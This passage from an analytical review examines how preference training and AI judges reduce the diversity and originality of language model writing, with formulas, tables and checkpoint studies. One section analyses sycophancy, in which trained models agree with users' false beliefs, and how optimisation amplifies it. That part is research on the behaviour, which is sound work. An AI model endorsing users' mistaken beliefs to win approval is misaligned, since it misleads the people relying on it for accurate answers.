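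The human ratings are an unreliable standard, however. Each story got only about 2.2 ratings, so even an excellent judge would have matched them imperfectly. More than 90 per cent of the participants were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian. Anyone who read those translations was partly judging an AI's prose, which may have hidden a difference people would have noticed in the originals.

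The earlier paper *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI judges with experts and non-experts. Experts rated human stories 1.25 points higher than AI stories on a five-point scale, while non-experts rated the AI stories 1.19 points higher. The AI judges shared the non-experts' preference but showed it more strongly, rating the AI stories 1.85 points higher.

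Tutone and colleagues expect a feedback loop where AI judges replace raters. The judges would favor machine-like prose when selecting training data and grading outputs, and the next models would write more of it. They didn't test this, and the risk depends on what the judge is comparing. If a developer uses the judge to choose between human and AI texts for a training set, it will tend to reject the human writing. In reinforcement learning, a model's answers are compared only with its own other answers, so a judge that gives every AI story 5 for creativity can't favor one over another. Among the AI stories alone, the judge's scores rose only very weakly, if at all, with unpredictability.

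### Training changed the writing more than the judging

A feedback loop would be more worrying if the training that makes a model's writing predictable also made it favour predictable writing as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. In each family, the base model, the supervised fine-tuned version and the DPO version wrote very short stories, and each then judged stories by the other family.

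They measured predictability as average surprise per token, which is the per-token measure of typicality with the sign reversed, so a predictable story scores low. They gave the scoring model the prompt before each story. Without the prompt, the opening words of any text are hard to predict, which makes short texts look original. A story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 without the prompt, while the base models' stories averaged about 2 with the prompt.

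Training made the writing more predictable. The OLMo-2 stories were 7.0 per cent less surprising after DPO than before any further training, and the Zephyr stories 24.0 per cent less, as measured by the other family's base model. Almost all of this drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained on any preferences.

In the judging test, each version compared 200 pairs of stories in both orders, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave that each story was better. They estimated how that probability changed with the difference in surprise, holding length fixed. For a typical pair, the OLMo-2 base model favoured the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points, and the DPO version by about 2.6. Zephyr's preference shifted slightly towards the less predictable story on the main measure. A larger shift towards predictable writing is still possible,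 but the upper bound is under 3 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

Nik Khah and Bahreini don't establish why training affected the model's writing and judging differently. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning and DPO directly change the probabilities of the answers a model writes, but don't train it to choose between two stories. The result may not hold for larger judges, or for reward models, which developers train to compare answers.

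The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, so a preference for predictability is hard to separate from a preference for the later model's stories. The researchers tried to make cleaner pairs by having one model write less predictable stories, but some of these didn't make sense. In one, a river appears on a map and is later missing from it. The two researchers, reading blind, preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs. An AI judge may therefore be right to mark down unpredictable text.

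Training did damage the judges in another way. When asked which of two texts was "more creative", both base models reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, but none of the trained versions did. Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. Every version reliably preferred the story when asked which text was "better". A developer who tries to protect novelty by having a small AI judge reward creativity could end up rewarding incoherent text.

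### When better ratings won't help

People mostly rejected jargon when two answers differed in little else, so the raters' tastes may not be why a trained chatbot uses too much of it. Collecting more ratings of ordinary answers, even from more careful raters, could leave jargon just as closely associated with good answers. The developer would need pairs in which jargon and quality vary independently. If a reward model inherited a bias from its base model, the developer needs more comparisons or a different base model. Human ratings may not be able to correct a bias in an AI judge, because the judge may never have been trained on them. The reward models' preference for lists matched people's, so a developer who wants fewer lists has to overrule the raters.

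## How optimisation enlarges a small bias in the ratings

Many of the preferences in these studies are slight. Juzek and Ward's participants, for instance, chose the abstract with more chatbot words only 52.4 per cent of the time. But even if a reward model learns a preference that small, a language model trained to maximise the reward can end up showing the preferred feature in nearly every response.

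The optimum of KL-penalised training multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is its score and β is the KL coefficient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Together these give the trained model's odds of writing answer A rather than answer B, when a share p of raters prefer A:

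$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the trained model writes A this often:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 52.4% | 52.4% | 72% | 99.99% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

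Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The last two columns are therefore the realistic ones in theory, but real training only approaches the optimum, and a developer who stops early leaves the model closer to where it started. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

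### Familiar answers among equally good ones

Zhang and colleagues apply this formula to typicality. Substituting their assumed score (usefulness u plus α times log-probability) into the optimum, with the base model as the starting model, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,[u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,u(x,y)/\beta}$$

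because $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power α/β. The exponent 1 + α/β is called γ. If α is zero, γ is 1 and typicality has no effect beyond its role in the starting model. If α is positive, γ is above 1, and answers that were already likely gain at the expense of the rest.

Suppose a model knows two equally good jokes about coffee and tells the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. If α equals β, γ is 2. Training then squares the two probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, and rescales them, so the trained model tells the first joke 0.36/0.52, or 69 per cent, of the time. If α is four times β, γ is 5 and the share is 88 per cent. With α at 0.4 and β at 0.1, for example, raters would choose the likelier joke only 54 per cent of the time, but the trained model would tell it 88 per cent of the time.

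The example assumes that the jokes are equally good. If the less likely joke were funny enough to win 55 per cent of comparisons when typicality didn't matter, the trained model would produce the two jokes about equally often at α = 0.4 and β = 0.1. If it were funny enough to win 62 per cent, the model would produce it about 95 per cent of the time. A small β amplifies raters' preference for quality as much as their preference for the familiar, so typicality decides the outcome mainly when the options are almost equally useful. Zhang and colleagues argue that such ties are common in creative writing.

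Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 from HelpSteer. With β at 0.1, that would give γ = 6.7 and a share of 94 per cent for the likelier joke. But they used averages per token, and calculating γ requires an α for whole answers.

An α of 0.57 can't apply to whole answers. If each token has a probability of about a third, a hundred extra tokens lower an answer's log-probability by about 110, which would lower its score by about 63 points. An answer that scores 1 point lower than another loses 73 comparisons in 100, so raters would never choose the longer of two answers, but they often do.

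If α applies to the average per token instead, then among answers of L tokens the exponent becomes

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{L\beta}$$

For jokes of 20 tokens, with β at 0.1, γ is about 1.29 and the likelier joke's share rises from 60 to 63 per cent, rather than to 94. For answers of 200 tokens, γ is 1.03 and the share stays at 60 per cent. The sharpening is strong only for very short answers, such as the name of an American state, or for a very small β. At β = 0.01, the likelier 20-token joke's share would reach 83 per cent.

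The per-token version can still produce a large change of a different kind. Two jokes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 hardly differ in average typicality. But suppose half of a model's answers are conventional and half unusual, and the conventional ones score 0.5 higher in average log-probability. Their reward is then higher by 0.57 × 0.5, or 0.285. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a conventional answer by about 17, which raises the share of conventional answers from 50 to about 95 per cent, regardless of the answers' length.

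That would make the answers less novel more than it would make them identical, because conventional answers could still differ from each other. The per-token estimate therefore gives less support to Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why a model keeps telling the same joke than to the claim that training makes writing more conventional.

Both calculations also treat the whole 0.57 as bias, although part of it may be a preference for clearer answers. They assume that preference training starts from the base model, when it normally starts from a fine-tuned one. Training would still favour text to which the base model assigns high probability, but the base and fine-tuned models' probabilities would no longer combine into a single exponent.

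Mode collapse isn't guaranteed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models give more varied answers than the data they should match.

### From a preference for agreement to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues work out what the same optimum does to agreement. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and set A to 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training changes the rate of agreement by

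$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,r/\beta}\right]}$$

where the covariance and the average are both over the starting model's own answers. The bottom line is always positive, so sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to have a higher value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones.

When β is large and optimisation therefore weak, the change is approximately

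$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\beta} \times \text{mean reward gap}$$

Here q is the starting rate of agreement, and the mean reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If the gap is positive, weak optimisation increases sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap to the raters. They look at mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each pair, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average the results. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean reward gap. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't affect it.

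Balancing the topics of the training data doesn't reduce the bias either. Raters can favour agreement with a user who supports a policy and with another who opposes it, and both preferences train the reward model to score agreement higher.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of pairs where only one answer agrees, and that the reward depends only on agreement. The 55 per cent already includes the effect of any preference for truth that counts against the agreeing answer. The mean reward gap is log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.43. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.22, raising the rate to 34 per cent. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.22¹⁰, or about 7.4, raising the rate to 76 per cent.

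A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs is partly protected, because q(1 − q) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the amplification when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge. In the example, a model that agrees 1 per cent of the time before training would reach only 7 per cent at β = 0.1. But at β = 0.01, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 500 million, so the same model would agree almost every time.

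Best-of-N sampling enlarges the preference even faster in this simple case. It returns the highest-scoring answer, however small the margin. If every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction, it returns an agreeing one whenever at least one of the N draws agrees. When each draw has a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, that happens 76 per cent of the time for N = 4 and 99.7 per cent for N = 16. In practice, answers also differ in other qualities, which would often outweigh a small advantage for agreement.

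### Why a majority for agreement may not be enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy doesn't always rise when raters usually prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that doesn't, because the mean reward gap depends on how much answers lose by as well as how often they lose.

For example, suppose that nine-tenths of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the other tenth are absurd and win 1 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of mixed pairs. The plausible answers have log-odds of +0.41 and the absurd ones −4.60, so the mean reward gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Because this gap is negative, weak optimisation makes the model less sycophantic.

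However, optimisation in this example is weak only when β is above about 10, a hundred times the top of the range that Slocum and colleagues report. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30 to 37 per cent, and at β = 0.1 it reaches 96 per cent. Stronger optimisation almost eliminates the absurd answers, and plausible answers that agree then become the most common. So although the theorem is correct, the mean reward gap does not reliably predict what happens at the optimisation strengths developers use.

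Strong optimisation can also reverse an increase in sycophancy. In an example based on a construction by Shapira and colleagues, agreeing answers score 1 and corrections score 0, except for one correction in a hundred that is excellent and scores 2. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30 to 52 per cent because most corrections score lower than agreeing answers. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, it falls to 0.2 per cent because the model now gives mostly excellent corrections.

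This is one possible reason why optimisation reduced some forms of sycophancy in Sharma's experiments. A simpler one is that the reward model favoured truthful answers on average in those tests. Both explanations are consistent with the theory, but we can't use it to predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall without measuring the reward model's scores.

A reward model can also reverse the bias in the ratings when raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. In one example from the paper, raters prefer answer b to d, d to c, and c to b, which no set of scores can reproduce. The mixed pairs lean towards agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07.

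Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is positive if the lean towards agreement is large enough compared with the reward model's error. This condition is strict. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, a lean of 0.20 guarantees a positive gap only if the reward model's predictions are within 1.8 percentage points of the true ones on average.

### Measuring the gap in real reward models

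Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a language model's first answer. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

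The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer. So the correction scored higher on most prompts, and optimising for these scores should reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

The percentage may also overstate the preference for agreement. The two sets of instructions could have produced responses in different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. In one version of the prompts they list, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts count towards the 30 to 40 per cent, some of the agreeing responses deserved their higher scores. In another prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, a suggestion that is hard to correct.

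They then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model that hadn't had preference training. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The new finding is that the gap carried over from one model's deliberately agreeable or accurate answers to another model's ordinary ones. The result doesn't test the other half of the theory, which links the gap to the raters, because nobody measured human preferences on these prompts.

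Shapira and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with a public version of it that had been trained with PPO, and found the PPO version more sycophantic. This fits the theory but doesn't test it closely, because the public version may not have been trained on any of the three rewards they measured.

They also conjecture that ratings by the people who wrote the prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models and language models than ratings by other people, because a rater is most likely to share the user's mistaken belief when the rater is the user. They didn't test this, which would require training a separate reward model on each group's ratings of the same answers.

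Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human feedback with written rules or AI supervision. That would help only if the replacement were less biased towards agreement than human raters are, but the AI judges in Bharadwaj's tests chose the sycophantic answer more often than people did.

### Narrowing without any bias in the ratings

The raters' bias discussed so far might be called a mistake. But training can also narrow a model's answers when the ratings contain no error, because people want different things.

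*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model practically disregards minority preferences. In the paper's simplest example, 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other. A reward model that learns this split exactly gives the first answer a slightly higher score. If training maximises the score with no KL penalty, the model gives the first answer every time.

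A KL penalty softens this, but the trained model will still match the raters' split only by coincidence. Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, 70 per cent of raters prefer tea to coffee, and the starting model suggests tea 1 per cent of the time. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 1, the trained model stays close to the starting model and suggests tea only about 2 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to offset the raters' preference, and the model suggests tea 98 per cent of the time. A β of about 0.16 would produce the raters' 70 per cent, but other questions would need other values.

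Xiao and colleagues stress that the starting model's habits persist, while Slocum and colleagues stress that the majority's preferences come to dominate. They differ in emphasis mainly because Xiao and colleagues concentrate on β = 1, where the trained model would match the raters if the starting model had no preference. At the smaller values of β that Slocum and colleagues call typical, the majority's dominance is the bigger concern, unless the starting model almost never gives the majority's answer.

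Both papers may overstate how much diversity is lost in ordinary text. Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B write pairs of answers to the same prompts, and found that the starting model often assigned one answer a vastly higher probability than the other. They treat this as evidence that collapse happens in practice. But two long texts will usually differ enormously in probability, partly because one is longer, even if they recommend the same drink. A model can express an opinion in thousands of wordings, so the probability of one wording is a poor measure of how often the opinion appears.

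Slocum and colleagues similarly argue that if a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal model would still use one of them nearly all the time. This is true if the person slightly prefers one word and β is small enough. If the person is exactly indifferent, the formula leaves the starting model's mix of the two words unchanged.

Narrowing can also be useful. If 80 per cent of raters recognise the right answer to a sum, a chatbot should give that answer every time, not 80 per cent of the time. Raters disagree on 37 per cent of comparisons in the dataset Slocum and colleagues trained on. The researchers accept that narrowing can help, noting that much of this disagreement is probably random error, which a strong majority rule filters out. But training treats a difference in taste like a mistake, because both appear in the data as minority votes.

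The narrowing can do harm even on problems with a correct answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40 per cent use another, but only the less popular technique works. At β = 0.1, the trained model would try the popular technique about 98 per cent of the time. In 16 attempts, it would have only a 24 per cent chance of trying the one that works, whereas a model that kept to the 60–40 split would almost certainly try it.

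This narrowing reduces diversity, but it can either raise or lower novelty, because the answer most raters prefer may be the more original one.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty makes the loss worse. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified model choosing among a fixed set of options, that two common reinforcement-learning algorithms eventually settle on one option if there is no penalty, even when several are equally good. Training gives a larger push to options that are already more likely, so an early lead tends to grow.

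*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and lists KL constraints among the methods researchers have used to counter the collapse.

Slocum and colleagues' complaint makes more sense once the penalty is split into its two parts:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \beta\, H(\pi)$$

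The first part, the cross-entropy, penalises answers that are unlikely under the starting model. The second part is the entropy of the trained model's answers, which is higher when they are more varied. Subtracting it from the penalty rewards variety. Because β sets the weight of both parts, a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from its starting behaviour also lowers the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose giving each part its own weight.

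The penalty protects diversity, but too little of it at the usual strengths. Raising β strengthens the penalty but has a drawback. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty lowers accuracy in training, although it preserves diversity if the starting model is reasonably capable.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that the penalty can lower the success rate much more on some tasks than on others. It trained a small Qwen model on tasks with checkable answers, using values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, and compared the results with a method that replays correct solutions from earlier in training. On one task, a β of 0.3 kept the diversity score at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Replay had a similar success rate but a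 diversity score of only 0.56. On a mathematical task, the same β cut the success rate to 21 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for replay. Because the rewards came from automatic checks instead of raters, these results do not show how much diversity the penalty would preserve in a chatbot trained on preferences.

Answers with exactly equal scores can be used to distinguish narrowing caused by a bias towards typical text from narrowing that needs no bias. If the raters score the two coffee jokes equally, exact KL-penalised training leaves the jokes' probabilities at 60 and 40 per cent for every value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the target of training can still be concentrated on a few answers when rewards are equal and the penalty is weak. In this formula, that happens if the starting model already strongly favoured one of the good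 answers.

Repeating the training several times from the same starting model would help to show whether the more likely joke gains because raters favour the typical or because an early lead grows by chance. In the first case, its share should rise above 60 per cent in every run, whereas in the second, the less likely joke should end up more common in some runs. Independent raters would need to confirm beforehand that the jokes are equally funny.

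## Novelty and variety before and after preference training

In theory, preference training can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that raters only slightly prefer. To test this, researchers need checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at each stage of training. Developers publish these for a few open models, so researchers can compare a model just before and just after preference training.

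### Games that punish predictable players

West and Potts used such checkpoints in their tests of random numbers and games. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with Llama-Instruct and with Tulu at three points: after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They tested each in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest test, each model was asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and 1,500 answers were collected. All the trained versions favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model also gave 7 more often than any other number, but the trained models' answers were distributed roughly ten times more unevenly on a standard measure.

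When asked for ten numbers in a row, every model used the eleven numbers more evenly, and the larger Tulu models did this better than the base model. But the trained models did it by avoiding repeats. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 contains none. In the trained models' sequences, zero was the most common number of repeats. People also repeat numbers too rarely when they try to make up random sequences.

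The models then played rock-paper-scissors and hide and seek against a program that could read their probabilities for the next move. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever would beat the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and the program searched the one the model was most likely to choose. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

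| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | +71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | +51.0 |
| Tulu after supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | +6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Finished Tulu | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model won about three in four rounds of hide and seek, while Llama-Instruct won fewer than one in three. Tulu lost 45 points in this game from supervised fine-tuning and another 36 from DPO. In rock-paper-scissors, it lost 6 points from fine-tuning and 13 from DPO. The smaller models show the same pattern in both games. So learning from preferences made Tulu more predictable than imitating example answers already had.

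### What predictability has to do with creativity

The games measure diversity and provide little evidence about the novelty of any single answer. West and Potts treat unpredictability as a requirement for good art, because the most influential art has to be new. But a player that picked hiding places at random would get the best possible score at hide and seek, and nobody would call it creative. The program also had the probability of every move, whereas someone reading a poem sees one poem and compares it with whatever else they have read.

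Low diversity can still become low novelty once enough people read the same model's output. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in four languages and counted the characters' names. With an ordinary prompt, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average. Names such as Elara and Elias came up often. A reader may find the name Elara inventive the first time, but an editor who has read fifty such stories won't. The study tested only finished models, so it doesn't show whether preference training caused this repetition.

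### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The most detailed comparison of training stages comes from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, from the open model family Olmo 3. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, ranging from school mathematics to short stories. To measure diversity, they used a program to represent each answer's meaning as a point in space, then averaged the distances between the 16 points, so 16 identical answers would score 0.

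Olmo 3 comes in three lines of models. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Every figure in the table is a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
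|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| RL-Zero, stories | skipped | skipped | 0 | 100 |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The Instruct line's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model, so its figure of 38 per cent is misleading and makes its losses look more balanced than they were. Diversity first fell by 62 per cent, and then a further round of fine-tuning on answers from a wider range of sources restored 24 points.

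DPO removed 37 per cent of the diversity that the Instruct line still had, but only about 11 per cent of what the Think line had. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from the Think line because little was left. That can't be the whole explanation, because these figures are already shares of the remaining diversity. The two lines also used different preference data, so the study can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the starting point. On stories the lines were much closer, with DPO removing between 15 and 18 per cent of what remained in each.

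The results also differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On one set of news summaries, DPO reduced the Instruct line's diversity by 53 points. At the same stage, the share of its summaries that an AI judge preferred to the reference summaries rose from 20 to 95 per cent, so most of what DPO removed there was probably not worth keeping.

The RL-Zero models kept their variety but solved only 50 to 61 per cent of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for the finished Think model and 80 per cent for Instruct. The AI judge rated most of their stories about as highly as the base model's. The models weren't trained to write stories, so, as expected, their stories stayed as varied as before. This also explains why RL-Zero could do without a KL penalty, although the theory predicts that training without one eventually leads to a single answer. Reinforcement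 learning concentrates the answers that it rewards, and this training didn't reward stories, so there was no particular reason for them to change.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether written-out reasoning was reducing diversity in the Think line by making the Think models answer without it. They report that diversity didn't recover on any task, but in their own figures it doubled for summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries were also much worse. The judge preferred only 12.5 per cent of them to the references, down from 38 per cent, so the regained variety may consist largely of bad summaries. On stories, diversity changed little (from 0.20 to 0.25), and the conclusion that training had narrowed the model itself seems right for that task.

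### Better stories of fewer kinds

On stories, both the Think and Instruct lines ended with 63 per cent less diversity than the base model. Karouzos and colleagues also convert the distances into an effective number of different answers, which would be 16 if all sixteen stories were unrelated. That number fell from 6.9 to 2.6. In both lines, the AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, still preferred the finished model's stories to those of the base model 97.3 per cent of the time.

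Most of that gain in quality, like most of the loss of variety, came during supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, the judge already preferred the Instruct model's stories 93.1 per cent of the time and the Think model's 96.8 per cent. DPO added about four points for Instruct and one for Think. A developer who stopped before DPO would have had stories that did almost as well with the judge and were only slightly more varied.

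I would not treat the 97 per cent as a measure of what people like, because AI judges tend to favour prose in the usual AI style.

Poor writing may also have inflated the base model's measured diversity. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, which suggests that the base model kept repeating phrases. A base model can also stray from a story prompt, and sixteen texts that stray in different ways count as very diverse.

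There is weaker evidence on how original a single story is, which none of the findings above measure. The stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini tested also became more predictable with training, again almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be helpful lowered an automated index of linguistic creativity by about 30 per cent. Both results suggest a loss of novelty as well as variety, but neither relies on readers' judgements of originality.

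### Losing errors and losing good answers

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are not worth keeping. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones.

On school mathematics, the base model got about half of its answers right. Its diversity was 0.172 among all answers and 0.135 among correct ones. The finished Think model's figures were 0.051 and 0.050. Diversity therefore fell by 0.121 overall and by 0.085 among correct answers, so about 70 per cent of the fall came from narrowing among correct answers and the rest from removing errors.

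The paper itself gives the share as 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, presumably because it averages differently. It gives 83 per cent for instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format, 38 per cent for one set of programming problems and under 10 per cent for another. Subtracting the published averages for the first programming set gives about 65 per cent instead of 38, so the split is only a rough guide. The comparison among correct answers also leaves out problems where a model got fewer than two answers right, so the base model's average covers the problems that were easier for it.

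Losing variety makes repeated attempts less useful, even on problems with one right answer. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each mathematics problem raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent. The finished Think model was still far more accurate overall, but it gained only 0.4 percentage points because its 16 attempts were nearly the same.

Stories have no correct answers, so researchers have to set a standard of quality instead. Shypula and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* and found, according to Karouzos and colleagues, that preference-trained models have more diversity among their high-quality answers. This can be true even when overall diversity falls. For example, a base model might write 16 stories, of which two are good and quite different from each other, while a trained model writes 15 good ones of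 three kinds. Someone who wants several different good stories gets more from the trained model, but someone willing to sift through a thousand drafts might do better with the base model, because its rare good stories could all be different.

The result depends on the quality standard, though. If the judge marks down unfamiliar writing, the standard will exclude some of the most original stories along with the bad ones, and the trained model will look more diverse than it is.

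### Who chose the preferred answers

The source of the preference data for Tulu and Olmo 3 makes their losses poor evidence against human raters. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on Tulu's training, describes a process without human raters. For each prompt, the developers collected answers from four models, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for originality or pleasantness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred answer, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected answer. The mix for the smaller model also included nearly 20,000 pairs in which the rejected answer deliberately broke one of the prompt's constraints.

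Olmo 3 was also trained mostly without a judge. Its developers followed *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which estimates that GPT-4o's scores for the smaller Tulu model cost about $10,000 and replaces them with the rule that an answer from a stronger model is always preferred to one from a weaker model. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. The Instruct line added some pairs that a GPT model had judged.

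So the variety these models lost at the DPO stage can't be attributed directly to human raters. This also weakens, at least for Tulu, West and Potts's suggestion that the poems are pleasant and unoriginal because people want pleasantness. West and Potts don't say who rated the answers used to train Llama-Instruct.

Human taste may have influenced the training indirectly. GPT-4o's scores may reflect preferences it learned from people in its own training. So may the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. For the Think line, the Olmo 3 developers used DeepSeek R1, another finished model, to write the example answers to ordinary chat prompts. If earlier training had narrowed R1's writing, Olmo 3 could have copied that narrowness before its own preference training began. Nobody has measured how much of the loss happened this way.

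*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the comparison needed to test the claim about raters, because it compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after RLHF. For summaries, RLHF made answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the study found no meaningful difference in diversity for following general instructions. Even the result for summaries doesn't show that raters dislike variety or, as Zhang and colleagues propose, favour typical text, because optimisation can narrow a model's answers when raters merely disagree.

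### Causes in the examples and the training method

The example answers are a strong alternative to the ratings as an explanation for the loss of variety. The Think line lost most of its variety while imitating examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Fine-tuning on a wider range of sources then restored some of it. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

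Imitation doesn't have to make a model's answers less varied, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. Suppose 70 per cent of people answer "tea" and 30 per cent "coffee". Two people's answers then match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. If a model gives each answer half the time, the probability for two of its answers is 0.50, so it is more varied than the people. If it gives "tea" 90 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.82, so it is less varied.

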